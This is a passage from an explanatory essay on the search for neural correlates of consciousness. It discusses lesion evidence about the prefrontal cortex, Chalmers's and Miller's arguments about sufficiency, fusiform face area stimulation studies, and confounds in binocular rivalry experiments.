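That conclusion leaves open what the area does for conscious vision. Many of its cells responded to the image that Logothetis's monkeys were apparently not seeing, so the cells' activity does not match the content of the experience very well. *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle* (Mckilliam, 2024) compares the area to a radio's on/off switch. Turning the switch off silences the radio, but the switch doesn't control the volume. Similarly, the primary visual cortex may determine whether later visual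 areas can affect experience, but not what the person sees.

According to *A little history goes a long way*, the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz, who did much of the work on blindsight, suggested that the damage matters because it may stop signals in the later visual areas from spreading normally to the prefrontal cortex. In one patient with blindsight in only part of the visual field, the prefrontal cortex was more active during conscious seeing than during blindsight. Nakamura and Mishkin removed the frontal and parietal cortex from one hemisphere of monkeys' brains and blocked information from the visual cortex from reaching those regions in the other hemisphere. The monkeys persistently behaved as if they were blind, although their visual cortex was intact.

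Damage at the start of the visual pathway and damage much further along can both abolish visual behaviour, so losing that behaviour after surgery doesn't show that visual experience takes place at the point the surgeon interrupted. Chalmers makes this point with the heart, which plays an enabling role for the brain. If someone's heart stops, they lose consciousness within seconds, but nobody thinks the heart is where experience happens. The heart is also necessary only where nothing else can pump the blood, since people with artificial hearts are awake and talking. A removal experiment can therefore show that a part is necessary in a given setting without showing whether it belongs to the basis of consciousness or only keeps that basis running.

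### The dispute over the prefrontal cortex

On some theories, information from the senses becomes conscious only when it engages the prefrontal cortex. Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017), in *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front*, argue against this view by citing patients who lost much of that region and stayed conscious. Patient A had most or all of his prefrontal cortex surgically removed on both sides. He later toured a neurological institute in a party of five that included two distinguished neurologists, and for more than an hour nobody noticed anything unusual about him. Patient KM lost nearly all of his prefrontal cortex on both sides in an operation for epilepsy, and his IQ rose afterward. A third man fell on an iron spike that went through both frontal lobes. He married, raised two children, worked, and never complained of trouble with perception.

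In a 2017 companion article, Brian Odegaard, Robert Knight and Hakwan Lau questioned whether a few null findings should falsify prefrontal theories. Part of the disagreement is about anatomy. Kozuch (2023) reports in *A Legion of Lesions* that Boly and colleagues think Patient A lost his entire prefrontal cortex, while Odegaard and colleagues think he lost only most of it. The difference matters because a remaining piece might have performed the functions of the whole.

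Kozuch adds many more patients. In 1923 the neurologist Feuchtwanger reviewed two hundred people with prefrontal damage and found problems with perception in only two. In a later study, surgeons removed tissue on both sides from the lower, outer or inner part of the prefrontal cortex in 23 patients, and extensive vision tests found no defects. But each of the 23 patients kept parts that others had lost. If those parts can stand in for one another, testing them separately would miss the connection, just as it did with the cell groups M and N. The few patients who lost nearly all of the prefrontal cortex are therefore more informative than the hundreds who lost only part of it.

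Defenders of the prefrontal theories also argue that this region is unusually good at reorganising itself after damage, which allows patients to recover. Kozuch thinks the evidence for this is weak, because adults rarely recover fully from brain damage of any kind. He is arguing against the theory that a visual state is conscious only when the person has a thought about being in that state. If damage stopped some of those thoughts, he expects that the person would have holes in their visual field that moved about, with colour missing in one place and shape in another. He also argues that these holes would have been hard to overlook, because doctors usually begin by asking patients to describe their problems, and then have them copy drawings and name colours.

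A temporary disruption leaves less time for reorganisation. In one experiment, magnetic pulses to the outer prefrontal cortex made volunteers worse at judging how confident they should be and less likely to say they had clearly seen a shape. Bor and colleagues later tried to produce such an impairment and failed. *Response to Ruby et al* gives some possible reasons. The region may not be critical for conscious perception, the network may adapt to the pulses within seconds, or a dose that is safe for volunteers may be too weak. If the network can adapt within seconds, hardly any removal could show that the removed region is unnecessary. Rapid adaptation could then explain away almost any negative result, so it needs independent evidence.

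Some results suggest that the front of the brain contributes to consciousness, but they don't show that it is necessary. Boly and colleagues accept that frontal damage can slightly raise the threshold for seeing some images that are shown for 16 milliseconds and masked by another image, but the patients do still see them. *Ischemic lesions to the inferior frontal cortex slow perceptual switching* (2026) reports that when people who had had strokes in the lower part of the frontal cortex looked at images that can be seen in two ways, their perception switched between the two less often. That suggests the region helps determine what people see and when it changes, but the patients still saw the images. Some patients also had damage in the parietal cortex, though not consistently in the places most likely to matter.

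*Decoding internally generated transitions of conscious contents in the prefrontal cortex* found that prefrontal recordings from monkeys without brain damage revealed which image a monkey was seeing, even when the monkey did not have to report it. This answers the objection that prefrontal activity reflects only reporting. It does not show that seeing requires the activity, because information about an image can reach a region that could be removed without affecting sight. Removal experiments on monkeys suggest that the region serves memory instead. According to *Neural Substrates of Visual Perception and Working Memory*, inactivating a small patch of the outer prefrontal cortex makes a monkey unable to remember a target at a certain location, but the monkey can still look straight at the target while it is visible.

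The evidence that consciousness needs the back of the brain is less direct than the evidence about the front. Boly and colleagues acknowledge that broad damage to the back on both sides is extremely rare. They rely partly on a study of head injuries in which 98% of the patients who were still in a vegetative state after a year had damage to the rear of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres. Patients with this damage had a 214-fold higher risk of a permanent vegetative state, while frontal damage did not predict the outcome. But the corpus callosum itself can hardly be necessary, because some people with epilepsy remained conscious after surgeons cut it completely. The torn fibres are more likely to be a sign of wider damage, and we can't tell from the statistic which part of that damage matters.

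On balance, the lesion evidence makes it unlikely that people need most of their prefrontal cortex to be conscious or to see. It does not rule out that they need some smaller part of it, or at least one of several parts.

### When only the report disappears

Damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobes can cause akinetic mutism, a condition in which patients follow an examiner with their eyes but do not speak or obey instructions. Boly and colleagues note that patients who recover typically say they were conscious throughout but had no motivation to respond. Someone who judged by behaviour alone might therefore mistake their failure to report experience for a loss of consciousness.

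Mckilliam gives the example of a rat with a damaged motor cortex, which is bad at finding its way through a maze. This does not mean that the motor cortex stores its memory of the maze. The rat needs the motor cortex to run, and the experimenter measures its memory by watching it run. Research on consciousness has the same problem wherever a lesion might affect speech, movement, attention or the willingness to answer. Nakamura and Mishkin's monkeys, for instance, behaved as if blind after losing the connections between seeing and acting, but they could not report whether they still saw anything.

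Patients can be conscious but unresponsive. Boly and colleagues cite estimates that this happens in about 20% of cases during anaesthesia and in about 35% of a certain kind of epileptic seizure. Even in the brainstem cases, researchers infer unconsciousness from the absence of response and the slow rhythms of the cortex. Dreams are conscious experiences during sleep, and people woken from rapid eye movement sleep report one about 95% of the time. This conflicts with Grady and colleagues' description of wakefulness as necessary for consciousness. Losing the ability to wake up is therefore different from losing all experience, though the two may usually occur together after a brainstem stroke.

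Blindsight raises the opposite doubt. The patient performs well on visual tasks while denying seeing anything, and researchers usually accept the denial. But the patient might have a faint experience and a high threshold for calling it "seeing". Eriksen raised this possibility about reports in general.

### Why Chalmers calls lesion studies dangerous

Lesions also raise a problem that better reports would not solve. Researchers often conclude that a brain area is not the neural correlate of an experience if the experience survives damage to that area, or if the area is active while the experience is missing. Chalmers thinks both inferences rest on the dubious assumption that a correlate in a normal brain must remain one in a damaged brain, so he calls lesion studies "methodologically dangerous".

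Activity in a brain area, N, might accompany seeing a face in every healthy person. That activity may matter because it makes information about the face available to the rest of the brain. If a surgeon cuts the connections just beyond N, the area can stay as active as ever while the person sees no face. N could still have been the correlate before the operation. If this result ruled N out, a suitably placed cut could rule out almost any candidate. An experience can also survive the loss of the area that supported it, if the brain reorganises and comes to rely on a different area. Its survival is then weak evidence about which area supported it before.

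Researchers could accept only "good" lesions, which leave the relevant organisation of the brain intact, but Chalmers doubts that anyone can identify these in advance. Small lesions can disconnect an area as thoroughly as large ones, and an area may depend on neighbours that seem to lie on a separate pathway. Defining a good lesion as one that preserves the correlation would be circular, since the correlation is what the researcher wants to test. Chalmers prefers to require a correlate to go with consciousness in a normally organised brain, including under unusual stimuli and limited electrical or magnetic stimulation. This requirement excludes most lesions from the definition and makes the brain's normal organisation a background attribute.

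Chalmers thinks lesion studies can supply indirect evidence about healthy human brains, which researchers can rarely monitor in enough detail to observe all the correlations they care about. He mentions a patient, D.F., with damage to the lower visual pathway, who could not consciously identify a vertical slot but could post an envelope through it without difficulty. Other patients, with damage to the upper pathway, can identify an object but cannot reach for it properly. This is reasonable evidence that the lower pathway has more to do with conscious vision in healthy people too, especially because the two kinds of damage have opposite effects. But the inference depends on the details of each case, and the researcher has to check whether the brain has reorganised itself since the damage.

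### Miller's tower of blocks

If all these practical problems were solved, an experimenter could switch any group of neurons off and on again without harming anything, and the volunteer's reports would be perfectly reliable. Miller (2014) argues in *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness* that removing neural activity step by step would still not reveal the real basis of an experience. He explains why with the game Jenga, in which players pull wooden blocks out of a tower until it falls.

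The upright tower stands for a particular experience, such as seeing a face, and the fallen tower for its loss. Each block is neural activity that correlates closely with that experience. Researchers have already discarded activity that correlates only loosely, and activity whose timing or known function shows that it merely comes before or after the experience. Miller colours the blocks to mark three groups that nobody can see directly in a real brain. The bottom third are yellow and stand for activity that leads up to the experience. The middle third are red and stand for the activity that makes up the experience, which Miller calls its constitution. The top third are blue and stand for consequences of the experience.

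Suppose there are ten blocks of each colour, and the experimenter removes yellow blocks one at a time. The tower still stands after five are removed but falls when the sixth is, so the experience needs five yellow blocks to set off the activity in the red ones. Suppose it also needs all ten red blocks and none of the blue ones. The smallest tower that stands then has five yellow blocks and ten red ones. By the standard definition, these fifteen blocks are the minimal sufficient set, but that set is too large because only the ten red blocks belong to the basis of the experience.

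Suppose, ignoring the yellow and blue blocks, that some of the red activity is redundant. In ordinary life all ten red blocks make up the experience, but any five would be enough, so no single red block is necessary. The experimenter can remove five, and the tower falls only when the sixth goes. This time the minimal set is too small, because it has five blocks and the real basis has ten. Which five remain depends on the order of removal, and any of the 252 possible sets of five would count as a minimal sufficient set.

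Both things may happen in the same brain. The smallest tower would then have five yellow blocks and five red ones. The real basis also has ten blocks, but half of the tower's blocks are wrong and half of the right ones are missing.

Chalmers anticipated part of the difficulty and suggested that if several minimal sets are always active together, their union should count as the correlate. This would put the missing red blocks back but wouldn't remove the yellow ones. Miller also responds to the possible objection that redundant blocks are unimportant because removing them doesn't change the experience. He argues that a science of consciousness should still investigate whether the redundancy exists and why, just as anyone who wants to understand a Jenga tower should know why some blocks come out safely.

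Miller's best proposal is to add blocks instead of removing them. The experimenter switches off all the activity that goes with the experience, leaves the general conditions for being conscious intact, and then stimulates one block at a time. If the volunteer reports the experience when only one block is active, that block is probably red, because it did not need a yellow block to set it off. This avoids the problem of the set being too large. The method cannot identify every red block, since adding a redundant one to an existing experience changes nothing. It may also fail if red blocks work only while connected to other active parts of the brain.

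Researchers can switch selected neurons on and off with light in mice, but when Miller wrote, doing this harmlessly in people was a long way off. Even in principle, the backwards game answers a question about constitution by producing the experience, which tests sufficiency in context, and removal alone, however precise, would not have answered that question.

### Part of the mechanism, but not a necessary part

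A redundant red block belongs to the basis of an experience even though the experience could occur without it. Mckilliam makes a similar argument about the prefrontal cortex by comparing it to a car's turbocharger, which uses exhaust gases to force more air into the engine. Many cars run without a turbocharger, and it usually does little at low speeds. But when a car has one, it seems natural to count it among the parts that turn the wheels.

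Mckilliam bases this on the idea that influence should run both ways between a mechanism and its parts. The turbocharger meets this condition, because pressing the accelerator makes it work harder and disabling it makes the engine less powerful. The starter motor doesn't, because pressing the accelerator has no effect on it once the engine is running. Nor does the dial that shows engine speed, because tampering with it doesn't affect the engine. A model of the car that left out the turbocharger would also predict less accurately what happens when someone presses the accelerator.

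He thinks the prefrontal cortex passes this test for overall states of consciousness. Damage there can leave people unable to pursue goals, and stimulating it chemically can rouse rats from anaesthesia. In the other direction, anaesthetics, psychedelic drugs and becoming aware that one is dreaming all change prefrontal activity. So even if Boly and colleagues are right that people can be conscious without a prefrontal cortex, it may still be part of the mechanism in people who have one.

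The argument identifies a real gap in the debate, since showing that a part of the brain is unnecessary does not show that it contributes nothing. But its positive conclusion is less secure. Drugs reach the whole brain, so they may change the prefrontal cortex directly rather than through a change in the state of consciousness. Mckilliam also describes overall states of consciousness partly by the abilities that come with them, such as directing attention and planning. If he wants to explain those abilities too, it is not surprising that the prefrontal cortex is part of the explanation. Someone who asks only whether the patient has any experience at all can accept that the region supports these abilities and still doubt that it is part of the basis of experience.

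### What is left after a removal

If a subject is unconscious after a well-run removal of one part, everything the subject still has is not, taken together, sufficient for consciousness. Drawing this conclusion requires a reliable way to tell that the subject is unconscious, but it does not depend on whether the missing part had a counterpart elsewhere, or on whether that part belonged to the basis of consciousness or only supported it. Bremer's comatose cats still had a cortex, a beating heart and haemoglobin in their blood. If they had no experience, these together were not sufficient for experience in those cats at that time.

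The condition of the remaining parts matters as well as their presence. Some animals with the same kind of cut later regained waking rhythms without regaining the missing connections, so the remaining tissue must have changed. The first day's result therefore shows only that the rest of the brain was insufficient in its condition that day.

When consciousness survives a removal, the result also shows that what remains is enough to sustain it. For Patient A, that was the rest of his brain and body, including his haemoglobin. The claim that the missing part is necessary goes further than either result, because it also covers subjects who have something else in its place or have had time to recover.

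## How do neuroscientists define sufficiency when the rest of the brain stays the same?

Patient A stayed conscious, so the rest of his brain and body was enough to keep him conscious. Neuroscientists would like to call something much smaller sufficient, perhaps the activity of a few thousand cells, but those cells could do very little without the rest of the person. Neuroscientists therefore usually claim sufficiency only for cases in which the rest of the brain works normally.

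### Chalmers's range of cases

Chalmers considers five possible ranges of cases, beginning with the widest, which is every case that the laws of nature allow. If a neural correlate had to be accompanied by its experience in all of these cases, none of the usual candidates would qualify. One candidate for visual experience is the inferior temporal cortex, where cell activity changed in step with the bar presses of Logothetis's monkeys. Almost nobody thinks that this area would have visual experiences if someone cut it out, kept it in a jar and put it into the right state. Anything that qualified would have to include parts of many brain regions, which is more than researchers mean by a neural correlate.

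The narrowest range of conditions is a normal brain in a normal environment, but under those conditions too many things qualify as sufficient. When someone looks at a tree, the primary visual cortex and the inferior temporal cortex both carry information that matches the experience, because one area passes it on towards the other. Even activity in the retina matches the experience to some extent. To tell these stages apart, researchers need cases in which they carry different information.

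Unusual images can create a mismatch between experience and activity in a brain area. When monkeys were shown a different image in each eye, activity in the primary visual cortex didn't match what they apparently saw. But activity in areas late in the visual pathway may match experience whatever image is shown, so Chalmers also includes direct stimulation of the brain. Suppose the candidate correlate is the inferior temporal cortex, and stimulating the next area along produces the experience while the candidate is quiet. The candidate probably isn't the correlate, unless there are two correlates at different stages. Chalmers allows only small, local stimulation, because a large enough current could disable most of the brain and leave the candidate active, which would be much like isolating it in a jar. He excludes lesions because they change the organisation that a correlate may depend on.

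Chalmers therefore defines a neural correlate of consciousness as a minimal neural system whose states are sufficient, "under conditions C", for the corresponding states of consciousness. Conditions C cover a normally working brain with any input and limited stimulation. Sensory input and the activity in small patches of the brain can vary, but the connections between the parts of the brain and their general working order stay the same. Chalmers doesn't list the blood supply or haemoglobin, but a normally working human brain has both.

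Owen and Guta take the clause to allow for enabling conditions, which let a correlate work properly. They also point out that the definition is meant for a whole species, so it has to fit brains that differ slightly from person to person. Chalmers himself says it is debatable exactly what conditions C should include, and thinks the choice is partly a matter of terminology.

Even within conditions C, the definition covers every input and every small stimulation, but a real study tests only a few of them on a few subjects. Chalmers concludes that researchers can get good evidence against a candidate, since a clear mismatch counts heavily against it, but that strong evidence in its favor is harder to find.

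### Why constants drop out of the correlate

When the range of cases is restricted, a minimal correlate excludes any attribute that is present throughout the range, whether or not consciousness depends on it. Suppose B is present in every case that conditions C allow, and someone proposes that the correlate is A together with B. Within that range, A occurs in exactly the same cases as A together with B, so if the pair is sufficient, A is sufficient by itself. The pair is then not minimal, and B is not part of the correlate. Similarly, if the range includes only ordinary kitchens, the minimal set for a flame excludes oxygen, because oxygen is present in all of them.

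Haemoglobin isn't neural, so it would be left out of a neural correlate anyway, but the same argument applies to neural activity that every normal brain keeps up, awake or asleep, such as the brainstem activity that keeps a person breathing. No experiment within conditions C could show that such activity belongs to the correlate of seeing a face, because the definition already excludes it.

The definition is still correct, because "A is sufficient under conditions C" is true whether or not B matters. The mistake is to leave out "under conditions C" and claim that A is sufficient on its own.

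### The fusiform face area

The best-studied example is the fusiform face area, a region of the fusiform gyrus on the underside of the temporal lobe that responds more strongly to faces than to other things. Mckilliam describes three kinds of evidence that link it to seeing faces. Brain imaging shows that its activity rises when people experience a face. Damage to it can impair the experience of faces while sparing much other perception. Electrical stimulation of it can change what people see when they look at a face.

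In *Electrical Stimulation of the Left and Right Human Fusiform Gyrus*, Rangarajan, Hermes and colleagues (2014) combined recording with stimulation. Their ten patients had severe epilepsy, and surgeons had placed electrodes on their brains to find where their seizures started. Five patients had electrodes on the right side and five on the left. In all, 26 electrodes lay on the right fusiform gyrus and 30 on the left.

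Nine of the patients first looked at pictures of faces and of other things, such as houses, cars or words. Thirteen electrodes on the right and twelve on the left picked up significantly stronger responses to faces. Then each patient looked at a real person in the room while the experimenters passed a current between two neighbouring electrodes, usually 2 to 8 milliamps for one to three seconds. The patient described anything that changed. The experimenters mixed in sham trials with no current, and repeated the real ones to see whether the same change came back.

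All five patients with electrodes on the right reported that faces changed. One told the experimenter, "You just turned into somebody else", and described a nose that sagged and moved to the left. Another said the person looked almost like a cat. A patient who saw a face become rounder said that the rest of the body stayed the same. None of the five patients with electrodes on the left reported such changes. Four saw things like sparkles or moving coloured lights, and the fifth noticed nothing.

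The recordings alone would have been misleading, because they linked both sides to faces. Rangarajan and colleagues suggest that the left side may serve other functions, such as retrieving the names that go with faces, which their patients did not have to do.

Schrouff, Raccah and colleagues (2020), in *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, stimulated 52 sites in the fusiform region in a later group of patients. Of the 24 sites that responded selectively to faces, only six distorted patients' perception of faces when stimulated. Stimulating three of the other 28 had the same effect, probably because the current spread to selective sites next to them. All nine were among the 31 sites towards the back of the region. Much of the activity that goes with seeing faces can apparently be disturbed without the patient noticing a difference.

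Stimulation can also disrupt recognition while leaving the appearance of a face more or less intact. Volfart, Rossion and colleagues (2023), in *Intracerebral electrical stimulation of the face-selective right lateral fusiform gyrus*, describe a 43-year-old woman, CJ, who normally had no trouble recognising people. During five seconds of stimulation she could not pick out a famous face among strangers, and she said all the faces looked the same. She did as well as usual with written names and pictures of buildings.

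Volfart and colleagues also mention a review of 44 cases of prosopagnosia, the loss of the ability to recognise faces. In 15 of them, the damage missed this part of the right fusiform gyrus entirely. So having the region intact is not enough for recognising faces, perhaps because damage elsewhere cuts off information it needs.

### From a distorted face to a slice in a dish

A distorted face shows that the stimulated activity affects an experience already under way. Seeing a face where there isn't one is stronger evidence for sufficiency. The science blogger Neuroskeptic (2017) reports in *Facephenes* that a 26-year-old man saw faces on an orange football and on a featureless box when Gerwin Schalk and colleagues stimulated his brain. One of Rangarajan's patients briefly saw a human face in a black spot on a television, and one of Schrouff's reported seeing a face with his eyes closed.

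Neuroskeptic concludes that earlier studies had shown the fusiform face area only to be necessary for seeing faces, and that Schalk and colleagues had now shown stimulation of it to be sufficient. That is right if "sufficient" means sufficient in a man who is awake and whose brain is otherwise working. Nobody expects a slice of the fusiform face area in a dish to see a face, even with a current running through it. The tissue and the current could be the same as in the patient, so if the outcome would be different, the rest of the patient must contribute something. (This is an expectation rather than a result. A slice of tissue can't report, so the usual methods could not test it.)

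The three kinds of evidence support narrower conclusions than "the fusiform face area is sufficient for seeing faces". Imaging and recording show that this region is more active when awake people see faces than when they see other things. The effects of damage and CJ's errors show that some people needed something in or near the region to perceive or recognise faces normally. Natural damage often extends to neighbouring cortex and the fibres beneath, so its effects are hard to interpret more exactly. Stimulation shows that a current at certain points can change how a face looks to an awake person, or make them see one that isn't there.

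Stimulation experiments show the effect of applying current at a site, not the effect of activity confined to that site. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* reports a patient in whom stimulating any one of four face regions weakened distant regions' responses to faces, including some on the other side of the brain. If a patient sees a face during stimulation, changes in several places at once may therefore be responsible.

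All the evidence comes from living people with haemoglobin in their blood, and the stimulated patients were all awake. If A is the activity and B is everything these people had in common, the results fit the claim that A and B together are sufficient just as well as the claim that A alone is sufficient.

### Core and total correlates

The philosopher Ned Block addresses the case of brain tissue in a dish by distinguishing, as Chalmers had, two kinds of neural correlate of consciousness (NCC). The total correlate is sufficient for an experience by itself, so it includes everything the experience requires. The core correlate is "the part of the total NCC that distinguishes one conscious state from another". Block calls the rest of the total correlate enabling conditions. For seeing a face, the core correlate might be activity in the fusiform face area. The total correlate would also include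 whatever that tissue would lack in a dish, and if that includes haemoglobin, the total correlate is not purely neural.

Klein, Hohwy and Bayne (2020), in *Explanation in the science of consciousness*, distinguish two possible meanings of "enabling condition". In the first, an enabling condition merely causes the core to become active. Activating the core in a dish by other means should then produce an experience, which Block clearly rules out. In the second, which Klein and colleagues think is probably the intended one, the enabling conditions work together with the core to produce the experience, as oxygen and the striking of a match together produce a flame. The background then contributes just as much as the core, and researchers call one part the "core" because of what they want to explain rather than because it does more.

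Mckilliam also worries that activity in the fusiform face area may not be enough for someone to consciously see a face, even if they are awake and have plenty of oxygen, because the brain can represent a face unconsciously. Researchers disagree about what makes the representation conscious. Some think the prefrontal cortex has to be involved, and others think the representation has to be integrated with other sensory information at the back of the brain. Counting these processes as "enabling conditions" would obscure the question that most divides the field.

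### What faces and houses have in common

Experiments on the contents of consciousness often compare two experiences, such as seeing a face and seeing a house. Klein and colleagues object that this comparison cannot detect any activity that both experiences require. As a simplified example, suppose that F is activity specific to faces, H is activity specific to houses, V is activity that all visual experience needs, and W is activity that every experience needs.

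| The volunteer is | F | H | V | W | Haemoglobin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seeing a face | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| seeing a house | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| listening to music with closed eyes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| unconscious | no | no | no | no | yes |

Comparing the first two rows picks out F and H but misses V and W. Comparing the face with the music also picks out V, although F and V change together. Only a comparison with the unconscious volunteer picks out W, and none of these comparisons picks out haemoglobin. What counts as the core therefore depends on which states a researcher compares.

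According to Klein and colleagues, comparing faces with houses supports only the claim that activity in the fusiform face area suffices for seeing a face when the participant is awake and the rest of the brain is intact. They see a conflict between the official definition and actual research, because the definition requires minimal sufficiency but researchers look for the part that differs between experiences, which is not sufficient by itself.

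The philosopher John Searle identified a related problem, which Mckilliam takes up. Experiments on perception change what a person is conscious of, but not whether the person is conscious. Even in the experiment that compares seeing a faint pattern with missing it, a volunteer who misses the pattern can still see the screen and feel the button. W is present on every trial, so the experiment can't reveal it, however many trials there are.

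Searle's point does not apply to studies that compare wakefulness with anaesthesia, because anaesthesia does change whether a person is conscious. But it changes many other things too. In the table, F, V and W all disappear when someone who was seeing a face becomes unconscious, so this comparison can't show which of them are necessary for consciousness.

In a 2016 review, Christof Koch and colleagues identified the correlate of consciousness as a whole with the union of the correlates of every possible content. Mckilliam asks why a bundle of correlates should be sufficient if none of them is sufficient alone. In the table, the union of F and H isn't sufficient, because it contains neither V nor W. Klein and colleagues think that what different experiences share would be a better guide. The full requirements for seeing a face and for seeing a house share V and W. If we add the music, all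 three share only W, along with haemoglobin if consciousness needs it. But we can't find what the full requirements share without first knowing them, and comparisons between contents don't reveal them.

### Fink's necessary feature

Fink thinks Chalmers's definition needs a necessary condition as well as a sufficient one. Doctors sometimes want to be sure that a patient under anaesthesia is not in pain. If they know only that certain brain activity is sufficient for pain, its absence doesn't show that the patient is free of pain, because some other activity might also be sufficient. For the same reason, two theories can't contradict each other if each includes only a sufficient condition.

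Fink's revised definition distinguishes particular events from types of event. Each particular neural event, such as the activity in one patient's brain during one moment of pain, has to be minimally sufficient for that moment of pain, but it need not be necessary. However, all the events that are sufficient for pain must share some feature that no other neural events have, and that feature is necessary for being a neural correlate of pain. Theories can then differ on what this feature is. Candidates include recurrent processing, in which later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones, and integrated information, which is roughly the information a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. An experimenter could look for a brain state that has only one of these two features and test whether it comes with an experience.

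This helps with the problems Fink set out to solve but does little about the background. He compares the search for the shared feature to drawing numbers from a pot. Suppose the first draws are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 3. All are smaller than 5, and all are larger than 0. A 7 would refute the first rule, and a −2 would refute the second.

If "recurrent processing" fits every neural event in ordinary volunteers, so does "recurrent processing in a brain supplied with haemoglobin". Researchers using Fink's method would look for an event that has one feature but not the other, but they cannot find one in ordinary volunteers. His definition keeps the claim that each event is sufficient but provides no new way to establish it.

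The necessary feature has a similar weakness. A doctor who used its absence to rule out pain would be assuming that no unexamined kind of activity can produce pain without it.

### Looking for what makes a difference

Klein and colleagues propose searching for difference-makers instead of correlates. A neural variable R is a difference-maker for an experience E if some intervention on R would change E while everything else relevant stays fixed. A full claim has the form "R1 rather than R2 makes the person have E1 rather than E2", where R1 and R2 are values of R, and E1 and E2 are values of E. For example, one pattern of activity rather than another may make a face look young rather than old.

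The paper uses an analogy from genetics. Geneticists name stretches of fruit-fly DNA after the eye colours they affect, such as white or vermilion. Each name describes what happens when that stretch changes while the rest of the genome remains in place. Nobody thinks that the stretch could produce an eye of that colour on its own.

The proposal also allows the background to alter what a neural event does. Klein and colleagues criticise the usual search for correlates because researchers tend to assume that the neural basis of an experience works the same way whatever else the person is experiencing, and whether they are awake or dreaming. They imagine a suffocating paranoia that arises only in someone who has taken marijuana and believes that the police are at the door. A researcher who studied only people who had taken marijuana would find that the belief made the difference, while one who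 studied only people with the belief would find that the drug did. Both would be right about their own subjects, but neither the drug nor the belief is sufficient alone. Klein and colleagues therefore want researchers to study many different contrasts, including ones that vary what they would usually treat as background.

This approach gives up the claim of sufficiency, so it doesn't tell us what would guarantee an experience. It fits the evidence better for that reason, since the stimulation studies show that activity in the fusiform face area makes a difference to how faces look. But Klein and colleagues accept that a difference-maker makes its difference only against some background, and the approach can reveal what a background attribute does only if somebody manages to vary it.

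Difference-makers are also very common. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that a well-lit banana is one for the experience of yellow. They would still count the banana, but give more weight to difference-makers with more specific and systematic effects. Haemoglobin would rank low by that standard, because losing it would affect every experience along with the rest of the body. Mckilliam draws a comparison with a house's electricity supply, which affects the radio but also the fridge and the lights. An attribute that ranks low is a poor means of controlling one particular experience, but the experience may still depend on it.

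### Experiments in both directions

Mckilliam agrees with Klein and colleagues that researchers should stop defining their goal as minimal sufficiency. But he would keep the test he applied to the turbocharger and the prefrontal cortex, which is that a mechanism and its parts should each influence the other. To test a part of the brain this way, researchers would bring about an experience while recording what that part does, and would also change what the part does to see whether the experience changes.

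The fusiform face area passes Mckilliam's test because seeing a face raises its activity and stimulating it changes how faces look, whereas a photograph of a face fails because changing someone's experience of the photograph doesn't change the photograph. The test therefore improves on simple correlation. But belonging to a mechanism is different from being sufficient for what the mechanism does, so this isn't a test of sufficiency either.

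The test also does not reliably separate background conditions from components. In Mckilliam's example, lighting a candle in a room changes the amount of oxygen, and changing the amount of oxygen affects the flame. The oxygen therefore passes the test, although most people would call it a background condition. He responds by also requiring a component to be a physical part of the system, which the oxygen in the room is not.

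Haemoglobin is harder to exclude in this way. Functional brain imaging usually detects changes in the oxygen that haemoglobin carries, so showing someone a face measurably changes the state of the haemoglobin in the fusiform face area. Depriving haemoglobin of oxygen also soon affects experience. And haemoglobin is inside the system under study, at least if that system is the whole living brain. It therefore seems to pass the test, although most neuroscientists would say that it only supplies the cells with oxygen. To exclude it, they would have to appeal to something else, such as how unspecific its effects are.

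Some parts of a mechanism fail the test because they stay the same while the mechanism works. Myelin, the fatty sheath around many nerve fibres, makes signals travel much faster, and removing it slows them down. But sending a signal along the fibre has no detectable effect on how well the myelin insulates it. Mckilliam still counts myelin as part of the mechanism, and so treats the test as a fallible guide. An attribute that stays the same throughout an experiment may likewise be part of the mechanism behind an experience, but recording it while the experience changes would not show this.

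## Which hidden variables have been found in consciousness experiments?

Some brain activity comes and goes with consciousness only because it follows another attribute that changes at the same time. Researchers have found at least four such confounds: the image in front of the eyes, the act of reporting, accuracy at the task, and the ability to respond at all. Unlike haemoglobin, all four can vary in a healthy volunteer, so later experimenters could at least partly separate each from consciousness.

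### The image in front of the eyes

The most direct way to look for the brain activity behind seeing is to show an animal two pictures in turn and record which cells respond differently. But the light entering the eye changes along with the experience, and much of the visual system responds to light whether or not the animal sees anything. Logothetis (1998) notes in *Single units and conscious vision* that many cells in the visual cortex respond to their preferred pattern even in an anaesthetised animal.

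In binocular rivalry, each eye is shown a different image and people and monkeys experience the two alternately, so the experience changes while the images stay the same. This helps only if a monkey's behaviour shows what it sees, so Logothetis and colleagues trained their monkeys carefully. In the later experiments, the monkeys held the left lever when they saw a sunburst pattern and the right lever when they saw other pictures, such as faces, butterflies and reptiles. They had to release both levers when the experimenters showed a physical blend of two pictures. To check the monkeys' answers, the experimenters mixed ordinary pictures and blends at random among the periods of rivalry, and they gave juice only after a monkey completed a whole observation period. The monkeys' switches during rivalry also followed the same statistical pattern as people's.

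In the first two stages of the visual cortex, about 80% of the cells responded in the same way whichever pattern the monkey reported seeing. In V4, a middle stage, the responses of 38% changed with the report, and about a third of those cells fired more when the monkey reported seeing the pattern they did not prefer. In the visual areas of the temporal lobe, about 90% of the cells followed the monkey's report. An experimenter who showed one pattern after another would have picked out all of these cells, including the large majority in the early areas that responded to the image regardless of what the monkey experienced.

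Comparable recordings from people are rare. Vanhoyland, Janssen and Theys (2025), in *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex*, recorded from four neurosurgical patients in a region that helps people recognise shapes and objects. They used flash suppression, in which an image suddenly shown to one eye makes the image already shown to the other eye disappear from view. Of 36 cells that preferred one of the two pictures, 23 followed what the patient saw. But 35 of the 36 responded less strongly when flash suppression brought their preferred picture into view than when the experimenters replaced one picture with the other. So even in cells that mostly follow the experience, the unseen picture seems to have some effect.

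Flash suppression can confound perception with novelty. Both of its conditions end with the same pair of pictures, but they differ in which picture came first and which eye received it. A cell might respond more to the second picture because it is new. In ordinary rivalry, perception switches without a new picture arriving, so novelty cannot explain the result. But the monkey's behaviour still changed in Logothetis's experiments, because it made a decision and pulled a lever each time the image it perceived changed.

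### The act of reporting

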